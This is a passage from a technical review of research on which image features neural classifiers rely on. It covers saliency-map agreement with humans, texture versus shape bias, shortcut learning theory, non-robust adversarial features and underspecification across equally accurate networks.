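Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with input-gradient maps from 84 networks. For each photograph they computed the rank correlation between the two maps. People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so the researchers also split the players into random halves and correlated the halves' maps, which gave 0.66. They then divided by this figure:

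$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{average correlation between network and human maps}}{0.66}$$

An agreement of 100% would mean that a network matched the players as well as the players matched each other. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement of the 84 networks, at 38%, or a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an agreement of 22%, no better than BagNet33, which can only use small patches of the image and classifies 63% of photographs correctly.

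Players tended to paint the middle of the picture, so Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one and used it as a baseline prediction for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat this average map, which ignores what is in the photograph. This could mean that networks use very different regions from people, or that raw gradients are a poor record of what networks use.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported the same decline with smoothed gradients, which are less noisy. Agreement peaked with a version of ResNet-50 trained on images containing small changes designed to mislead it. Its maps accounted for about half the variation in the human maps, though this figure is on a different scale from DenseNet121's 38%. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The researchers think this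 is because those networks relied on features such as background textures, statistics of the whole image and printed labels. In their examples, a network's maps highlight watermarks and backgrounds that people had left unpainted.

Fel and colleagues suggest two reasons why better networks seem to rely on features less like those people use. The newest networks may have overtaken people on ImageNet, or they may exploit shortcuts in it, which the researchers consider equally likely. Both explanations assume that the gradient shows what a network uses. But a gradient can miss a decisive feature, as with the saturated eye signal, so some of the apparent decline in similarity could come from the gradient maps.

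A further experiment by Fel and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses no network maps. They tested how well 199 people and the networks could detect animals in photographs with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible. Maps from the earlier game with two human partners determined which pixels were important. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared, and again the more accurate networks tended to be less like people. BagNet33 was the most similar to people. This makes it less likely that the decline in similarity is only a fault of gradients, although photographs with most of their pixels hidden are unlike those the networks were trained on. The ClickMe comparison is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

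### Training a network on human maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to produce maps closer to the human ones, a procedure they call harmonization. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Harmonization adds a penalty for the difference between the network's gradient map $g$ and the human map $h$. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

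$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \right\rVert$$

Here $P_i$ shrinks and blurs a map to the $i$-th of several scales, so the maps must match in both outline and detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only areas of above-average importance count. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the maps matter relative to the labels.

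The largest change was in a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and it was 4% more accurate on ImageNet. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 agreed much more with people but gained hardly any accuracy.

Higher agreement is expected from networks trained to agree, and Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiments showed that training can improve the look of a map while barely changing how the network classifies. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment with hidden pixels, where harmonized networks also behaved more like people even though their training had not targeted this. This suggests that harmonization changed which features the networks used as well as their maps. It also shows that networks can use more human-like features without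 losing accuracy.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, allow a more direct comparison because researchers can ask them where they would look. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 to point to every place they would examine in 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes, either to find a named object or to remember the scene. Zhang compared the answers with the eye movements of people given similar tasks.

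When the object was present, the models' search maps had an average correlation with the human ones of 0.73 for Qwen3-VL and 0.70 for Gemma 4, partly because models and people both went straight to the object. When it was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.40, so the models could still partly predict where people would look for, say, a missing bottle. When the task was to remember the scene, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.48. What people find important in a photograph depends heavily on their task. In scenes that contained the object, Qwen3-VL's search maps had a correlation of only 0.15 with the gaze of people who were memorising the same scene.

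These answers are predictions of where to look, and a model could predict human gaze well while using other parts of the image to recognise objects. Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights, which are internal numbers that set how strongly each part of the input influences the next processing step. These maps matched human gaze less well than the models' answers did.

A good match between attention weights and gaze can be misleading as well. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. Two models wrote their captions with an LSTM, an older type of network for text, and their agreement with people was 81–89% as high as the agreement between people. The other two used a transformer, the type behind current language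 models, and reached only 47–74%. But the LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches of the image, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the patches, so an almost flat map can score well.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, tested people and models with the same intervention instead of using maps. They used an image editor to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited versions. They collected descriptions from 227 people and 19 vision-language models, and measured an object's importance by how much the descriptions changed when it was removed. No person saw two versions of the same scene.

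The models agreed with people about the most important object in 57–65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%, so the gap is fairly modest. The models' descriptions depended more than people's on objects that were large, central or visually striking, and less on whether a person was in the scene. In one photograph, removing a fishing rod changed people's description from "fishing equipment" to "a bunch of trash", but for all 19 models some other object mattered more.

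Wen and colleagues also checked whether maps made with raw attention, Grad-CAM or a combination of the two would have given the same result for one model, a small version of Qwen3-VL. The average rank correlation between an object's importance on the maps and the effect of removing it was between −0.24 and −0.34, so objects that looked important on the maps tended to matter slightly less. This may depend on how they merged the separate maps for each word into one. Still, anyone who had compared people with this model using only its maps would have misjudged how they differ.

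### A cat with an elephant's skin

Even accurate maps would show only where the important regions are. Fel (2024), in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, gives this as a possible reason why such maps helped users little in complex cases. A second line of research therefore studies what kind of cue a model uses, wherever it appears in the image.

The best-known experiment is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The researchers first tested CNNs and people on silhouettes and line drawings, and the CNNs did much worse. But these pictures are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, and that difference alone might explain the errors.

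They therefore made images in which two cues conflicted. A technique called style transfer repainted a photograph of one object with the texture of another, giving for example a cat with an elephant's skin. They produced 1,280 of these from photographs and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly on their own. People and networks then chose among 16 categories. The measure was the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue:

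$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, which classified the cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The other three networks also relied more on texture than on shape, with shape biases between 17.2% and 42.9%.

This preference was not built into the design of the networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. The new network had a shape bias of 81%.

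Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture. The transferred texture also covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. This favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from every position. Finally, people answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

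Their more basic point is that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. A network may follow the texture when the two cues conflict, yet still recognise an ordinary cat well when the fur texture is removed from the image.

Kim, Lee and colleagues add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that the ratio doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all of ImageNet's classes instead of 16, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. In most cases it matched neither, so the shape bias describes a minority of the networks' answers.

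Kim and colleagues then made separate shape and texture images that both people and networks could recognise. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The new figure also depends on the choice of images, since the researchers picked classes with an especially distinctive shape or texture. But if changing the images can remove the preference, the original experiment can't establish that CNNs favour texture in general.

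### Taking one kind of cue away

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by suppressing one kind of cue at a time. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, and altered each in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object.
- **Texture:** they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
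- **Colour:** they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked its category from a list of names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals, for people and four of the networks. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained to match photographs with their captions.

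| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% without local shape, and because the two models have the same design, the difference came from training. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than 25% even with modern training.

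Comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons within one, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This may explain part of the difference between 80% and 28%. Within a column, people and networks faced the same alteration. The older ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy without texture and people lost 2%, so it depended on texture more than people do, even if it depended on local shape even more.

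Altering a photograph to remove a cue can also confuse a network for other reasons. For instance, shuffling tiles creates sharp edges between them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, so the newer networks may already have been partly accustomed to such damage.

The researchers also trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images and found different patterns:

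- **Medical images.** Removing colour caused a substantial drop on four of the five collections. The fifth consists of chest X-rays, which have no colour to begin with. Smoothing the texture did moderate harm on images of tissue and blood cells, but little on photographs of the retina and skin.
- **Satellite and aerial images.** Smoothing the texture caused large drops on all five collections, and removing colour also did noticeable harm. Shuffling mattered less than it did for ordinary photographs.

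These differences make sense, since a field or a residential area looks much the same with its tiles shuffled. They also mean that a finding about texture or local shape in ImageNet networks may not hold for a classifier trained on other data.

### Do newer networks see more like people?

On the ClickMe maps, ConvNeXt agreed less with people than older networks did. But when Burgert and colleagues removed local shape, a ConvNeXt model came much closer to people than the older ResNet-50 did, keeping 61% of its accuracy compared with 76% for people and 28% for ResNet-50. The two studies may have used different versions of ConvNeXt, but they still show opposite trends.

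Both can be right because they measure different things. The maps compare which parts of an image people and networks rely on, while the suppression test compares how well they recognise images after a feature is suppressed. If a network recognised a cow partly by the grass, its map would differ from human maps, but it would still do well on shuffled images because shuffled grass still looks like grass. CLIP ViT scored 76% without local shape, the same as people, but this doesn't show that it uses the same features.

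### Should a classifier use the beak or the ears?

The ClickMe results support the idea that people recognise animals by their faces. Players painted the faces, which include the eyes, but the published summaries don't rank eyes against beaks or ears. A map that highlights the eyes may therefore be closer to human behaviour than it seems to a viewer who expected a bird's beak or a cat's ears. The parts people name when asked are also not necessarily the ones they use, and the parts they use may change with the task, as their gaze does.

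The suppression tests can't answer this question either, because they remove a kind of cue from the whole image. In photographs 224 pixels wide, the size Burgert and colleagues used, each tile of the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A cat's eye can fit inside one tile, so shuffling the tiles can leave the eye intact but change its position relative to the ears. The smoothing filter keeps strong edges, so it may leave the outline of a slit pupil visible. A cat-and-dog classifier that depended entirely on pupils could do well on both tests and appear to need neither shape nor texture.

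Even if people did rely on ears, that would not make ears the right feature for a classifier. ClickMe players had to convey one category out of a thousand, while the home-made classifier only had to separate two. If its maker still wanted it to use ears, for instance to recognize sleeping cats, they could train it on human maps or on more photographs of cats with closed eyes.

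## Why does a network come to weight one feature more than another?

The features a network uses depend on its training data, the learning process and chance. The data determine how reliably each feature indicates the label. The learning process, which includes the network's design and the algorithm that adjusts its weights, makes some features easier to learn than others. Chance plays a part because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the images in random order. A bright patch over the eyes could result from any of these, and the remedy depends on which. New photographs would help if the old ones contained too many open eyes. If chance was responsible, training the same network again might be enough.

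### Predictivity: how often a feature gives the right answer

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two species of bird that differ in eye colour and beak shape. The eyes are visible in 70% of the training photographs, and their colour then always identifies the species. A classifier that used only the eyes would be right on those 70% and, by guessing, on half of the remaining 30%, so the eyes have a predictivity of 85%. If the beak is visible in 80% of the photographs and its shape then always identifies the species, its predictivity is 90%. These figures depend on the photographs in the training set, so the eyes could be more predictive than the beak in a different set.

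Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a network's reliance on a feature depends on both how predictive the feature is and how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the image. A network can rely too heavily on a less predictive feature if that feature is more available. If only predictivity mattered, this classifier would rely mainly on beaks and use the eyes as a supplement.

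### A dataset with one shortcut and one core feature

Nobody knows exactly how predictive or available each feature is in ordinary photographs, so Hermann and colleagues made artificial data in which they could set both. Each example has a label $y$, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Both come from a normal distribution that depends on the label:

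$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\,\mu_s \\ y\,\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

Each feature is positive on average in one class and negative on average in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The number $\sigma_{sc}$ sets how strongly the two features vary together within a class. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so the predictivity of feature $i$ is

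$$\rho_i = P\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. A predictivity of 85% corresponds to $\mu = 1.04$, and 90% to $\mu = 1.28$.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers, in which each feature lies along its own random direction $w_i$:

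$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ is the feature's amplification. Raising it doesn't change the feature's predictivity, but makes the feature account for more of the variation in the input, much as part of an image does when it is larger, has more contrast or appears several times.

The second way to change availability is nesting, $\eta_i$. Before adding the two parts together, the researchers can pass one of them through $\eta_i$ layers of a random network. The classifier then has to undo those layers to recover the feature, so more nesting makes the feature less available.

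A simple linear model shows why amplification matters. Let its output be $v_s\alpha_s z_s + v_c\alpha_c z_c$, where $\alpha_i$ is the amplification of feature $z_i$ and the weights $v_s$ and $v_c$ start at zero. A training step changes $v_i$ in proportion to $\alpha_i$, and the output multiplies that change by $\alpha_i$ again, so the feature's contribution at first grows in proportion to $\alpha_i^2$. If two features are equally predictive and one has twice the amplification, its contribution initially grows four times as fast. A linear model can correct this imbalance later in training, because the core feature continues to predict the remaining errors.

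### Reliance and shortcut bias

To see which feature a trained model used, Hermann and colleagues gave it 900 probes, made by combining 30 values of the shortcut feature with 30 values of the core feature. The two features disagree in half of the probes. Reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,j})\Big| - \Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,j})\Big| \right)$$

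where $n$ is the number of probes and $\hat{y}_j$ is 1 if the model puts probe $j$ in the positive class and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct, because two imperfect features together may give better predictions than either alone. The researchers therefore compared each model with the optimal classifier for the same data:

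$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The main experiments use $\sigma_{sc} = 0.6$. At that value, with eyes as the shortcut (85%) and beaks as the core feature (90%), the optimal classifier gives beaks about two and a half times as much weight as eyes. It is right 90.7% of the time, less than one percentage point more often than a classifier that uses beaks alone. Its reliance is about −0.67, so a network with a reliance of −0.40 would have a shortcut bias of 0.27, although it would still use beaks more than eyes. The bias would have to exceed 0.67 for a network to rely more on eyes than on beaks.

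### What raised the bias

The main experiments used eight-layer networks and a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. The networks favoured the shortcut when it was equally predictive but had higher amplification. With enough amplification, they could favour it even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, the figure for the eyes, when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature.

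Hermann and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the network. Deeper networks had a larger bias, as did networks with a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between their layers. Linear models had almost no bias, but adding a single hidden layer with ReLU produced it. Networks also favoured a feature with little nesting over one with more.

The same effect appeared in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions, with the circle's colour as the shortcut and the square's colour as the core feature. When both colours were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as its area grew. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than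 the object does.

### What the kernel analysis proves

Hermann and colleagues also studied the bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs. For a very wide network, the neural tangent kernel describes how much training on one input changes the output for another, and training the network is approximately the same as kernel regression, a simpler procedure.

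The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer. It changes the amplification of one feature slightly and calculates how much the function learned by the network changes. In a linear network, the result is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplifications. In a ReLU network, it is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

$$\alpha_s\,\mu_s > \alpha_c\,\mu_c$$

If two features are equally predictive, the network is biased towards the one with more amplification. If eyes are 85% predictive and beaks 90%, the network is biased towards the eyes once their amplification is more than 1.24 times the beaks', even though the beaks are more predictive.

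That figure is only an illustration, because the proof assumes that examples of the same class barely differ. Both features would then be almost perfectly predictive, unlike the eyes and beaks here. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation, and the two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative. It therefore shows the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

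Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that without the assumption of small differences, linear networks can favour shortcuts too. They considered training data made up of groups of unequal size, such as many cats with open eyes and a few sleeping cats. If the average images of the groups point in unrelated directions, the final weight on the direction of group $k$ has size

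$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{v + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data, $m_k$ is the length of its average image (treated as a list of numbers), and $v$ is the average variation within groups. Take two groups with shares of 45% and 5%, both with $m_k = 1$. If $v = 1$, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger group counts more than six times as much. If $v = 0.001$, both weights are close to 1 and group size hardly matters.

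Here the preference begins with the data, since group size depends on which photographs someone collected. Group size then affects learning, because the network learns the features of larger groups faster. Lim and colleagues measured something similar in a ResNet-18 on two sets of real images. They defined availability as how closely a labelling of the images matches the patterns the network learns fastest. Labels based on shortcuts had higher availability than the correct labels, and the network's predictions were closer to the shortcut labels. This is weaker evidence than the results from artificial data, because they found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

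*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise reports that networks quickly pick up the features that vary most in the raw data. In its example dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variation in the images.

### A preference for simple features

Many researchers describe the same tendency as a simplicity bias, meaning that networks learn simple functions more readily than complicated ones. "Simple" is hard to define, however. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several definitions, including a class boundary made of few straight pieces, a pattern that changes slowly across the input, and a feature that a linear model can read from the network before training. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most practical cases.

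For a precise test, Paren used parity. The input is a string of $d$ bits, about half of which matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. Changing any relevant bit flips the label, so the network has to find all of them. A longer string makes the feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive.

Transformers tolerated label errors well but had trouble learning long parities, even highly predictive ones with plenty of training data. Multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, were less tolerant of errors but kept improving on long parities with more data. Two designs trained on the same photographs might therefore use different features. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptrons and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate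 the effect of the design.

### When would eyes win over beaks?

These results suggest that a network could rely on eyes that are 85% predictive instead of beaks that are 90% predictive if the eyes were much easier to extract. But a bird's eye usually covers fewer pixels than its beak, and the ResNet-18 experiment suggests that a smaller area makes a feature harder to extract. Something other than size would therefore have to make the eyes easier to extract.

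One possible reason is contrast, because a dark pupil in a bright iris produces large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is consistent appearance, since an eye looks roughly round from many angles, while a beak changes from a long triangle in profile to a small patch from the front. The eyes might also be visible in more of the photographs, but that would also make them more predictive, so the figure of 85% might be wrong.

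A network can learn to rely on a feature as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10. Within each class, they put the same colour at the same position, choosing the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images classified 94% of the test images correctly, but one trained on the altered images classified only 16% of the same unaltered test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%. The rest of each training image was intact, so the network could have learned to recognise the objects, but it mostly learned the pixel instead.

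Eyes are a much weaker cue than this pixel, which was always visible, in the same place and perfectly predictive. Nobody has shown that contrast or consistency explains why a network used eyes. To test the contrast hypothesis, someone could train one set of networks on the original photographs and another on copies with lower-contrast eyes, keeping the colours recognisable and the beaks unchanged. If contrast was the reason, the second set should rely less on the eyes.

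### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use predictive features people can't perceive, as well as visible ones such as eyes and beaks. Training rewards any signal that improves the predictions. They wrote that, to a classifier, "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

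Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to give a wrong answer. Researchers had often treated these as flaws in the network. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of the changes alter real but fragile features of the data. For a task with two classes, labelled −1 and +1, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and non-robust if a small, deliberately chosen change $\delta$ can reverse that agreement:

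$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

To test the idea, researchers slightly changed the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a different class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class. In one version, the original class determined the new label, so every bird was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled.

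"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a network trained on images with tiny changes that made another network misclassify them. Each image was labelled with the wrong class, so a bird changed to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat". The new network was then tested on ordinary images with the correct labels. If it had learned only what people can see, it would have called birds cats and got almost everything wrong. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In another version, with new classes chosen at random, it was right 63.3% of the time. The tiny changes therefore carried information about real cats that the new network could learn.

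Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the version with random labels also contained faint traces of visible features. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on that version, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the version with fixed labels. The 43.7% from the fixed-label version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-label version.

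In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fooled one network but almost never another. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples with the wrong labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the changes had taught it nothing useful about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

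In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated the two types by testing changes to images on four extra copies of a network, trained from different random starts. A change that also affects the copies' outputs has probably altered a feature of the data, while one that affects only the original network has exploited a flaw in that network. Many of the smallest successful changes exploited such flaws, but with larger changes, most adversarial examples altered features of the data. The researchers also repeated the relabelling experiment, and networks again learned from images that looked mislabelled.

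Non-robust features may be useful for only one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained mainly non-robust features. With ordinary labelled training on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the networks kept 65% of the accuracy they reached with normal images. With contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered versions of the same image, they kept only 7%. Networks trained on robust features kept 88% and 78% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts of a particular training method than real properties of objects.

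The line between visible and invisible features isn't sharp. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features are closely tied to patterns that people can see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of the images.

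A saliency map that highlights the eyes could be marking a fine pattern of pixels that nobody would call an eye feature. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people as long as networks use such features.

### Equally accurate networks can use different features

The training data often allow several equally accurate solutions. For example, a network might identify cats equally well by their pupils or their ears. Researchers call this underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines it as the existence of several models that are equally accurate on data like the training data but differ in other ways, such as their accuracy on other kinds of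 data.

In *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani used 14,380 photographs of 66 bird species. Most networks had error rates below 2%, yet Grad-CAM maps from two networks highlighted entirely different parts of the same bird. Even when the researchers changed only the random starting weights, the maps sometimes marked the wing, sometimes the head and sometimes both. Their explanation is that each network finds one sufficient way to identify the species and may overlook other good features.

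To remedy this, they averaged the maps of 11 networks. The maps were made with LIME, a method that alters regions of the image and records how the output changes. When 26 experienced birdwatchers rated how well the maps highlighted the important areas, the median rating rose from 4 to 5.5 out of 7. The average map may show more of the features that could identify a bird, but it doesn't show which ones any single network used. Some of the differences between the networks' maps also came from LIME, which can give different maps for the same network.

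Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of chance. They trained 100 copies of a network at a time and varied only the starting weights, only the order of the images, or only the units that training randomly switched off. They also trained copies with all three varying. On CIFAR-10, the copies in this last group were about 87% accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. For pairs of copies that gave an image the same label, the researchers then measured how far the most important pixels overlapped:

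$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of pixels among the top } k \text{ in both maps}}{k}$$

Researchers used four attribution methods, including gradients and occlusion, and concluded that equally accurate networks may rely on different features. On images, the sources of randomness did not clearly differ in their effect on the attribution maps. The researchers also warn that low overlap between two networks' maps doesn't prove that the networks work differently, since the maps may be unreliable. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, treats differences in explanations and differences in predictions as separate effects of the same problem, because two networks can agree on every label and still have different maps.

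Chance only partly determines how a network weights features, however. More than half of the standard adversarial examples in Nakkiran's test also fooled a new network with a different random start, so the networks must have had a good deal in common. Chance plausibly matters most when several features are about equally predictive and available, and much less when one is far ahead.

### Why one trained network can't answer the question

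It is hard to tell why a single network uses eyes. Its weights may show that it does, but a network that uses eyes because the photographs favoured them could look exactly like one that uses them by chance. Predictivity and availability are also difficult to measure in real photographs, because someone would have to identify the competing features and record where each is visible. The most direct way to find the cause is to train more networks, with other photographs or other random starts, and compare what they learn.

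One way to study this is to change the training data and see whether the learned features change. Hermann and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a set of images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds shown against the opposite background fell, and it fell much more than an optimal classifier's.

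Next, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, or by removing patches of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. The networks relied more on the bird when the background was harder to use, which supports the idea that availability affects how networks weight features. But some of these changes may also have made the background less predictive, because a grey or noisy lake is harder to recognise as water.

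Training several copies of a network on the same data shows how much its reliance on a feature is due to chance. If nine out of ten copies of the cat-and-dog classifier relied on eyes, the data or the learning process would probably be responsible. If only three did, chance would have played a large part in the original result. Ordinary copies may all find the same easy feature, so Teney and colleagues trained several models together with a constraint that forced them to work differently. This can reveal other usable features, but not how often normal training would find them.

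The two approaches work best together. A researcher could train ten copies of the network on the original photographs, ten on a set in which cats and dogs have visible eyes equally often, and ten on a set in which the eyes have lower contrast. If the second group relied on eyes less than the first, that would suggest that the choice of photographs was a cause, while a similar drop in the third group would suggest that availability was.

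It is also possible to trace a prediction back to particular training images. The influence of training image $i$ on the score for a new photograph $x$ is the change in the score when the network trains without that image:

$$I_i(x) = S_c(x;\ \text{all images}) - S_c(x;\ \text{all images except } i)$$

Calculating each training image's influence exactly would require training a new network without that image, and repeating this several times to average out chance. In practice, researchers estimate the influence from gradients, or train many networks on random subsets of the data and compare their scores. If the training images with the most influence on a "cat" prediction were nearly all close-ups with bright, open eyes, that would suggest the network learned to use eyes from those images. But close-ups also show ears, whiskers and fur clearly, so a stronger test would be to retrain without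 the photographs that show the eyes clearly, and compare the result with networks trained without an equal number of other cat close-ups.

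## Can the saliency map, or the person reading it, be mistaken?

Both the map and the person reading it can be mistaken. A map may highlight a cat's eyes because of how the attribution method works, regardless of what the classifier has learned. A viewer may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. Studying the map more closely won't reveal either mistake, so researchers test attribution methods on networks when they already know part of what the network has learned, and test viewers by asking them to predict what a network will do.

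### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

If an attribution method produces nearly the same map for a trained classifier as for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, the map can't be showing what the classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In one test, the researchers computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomized only one layer. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

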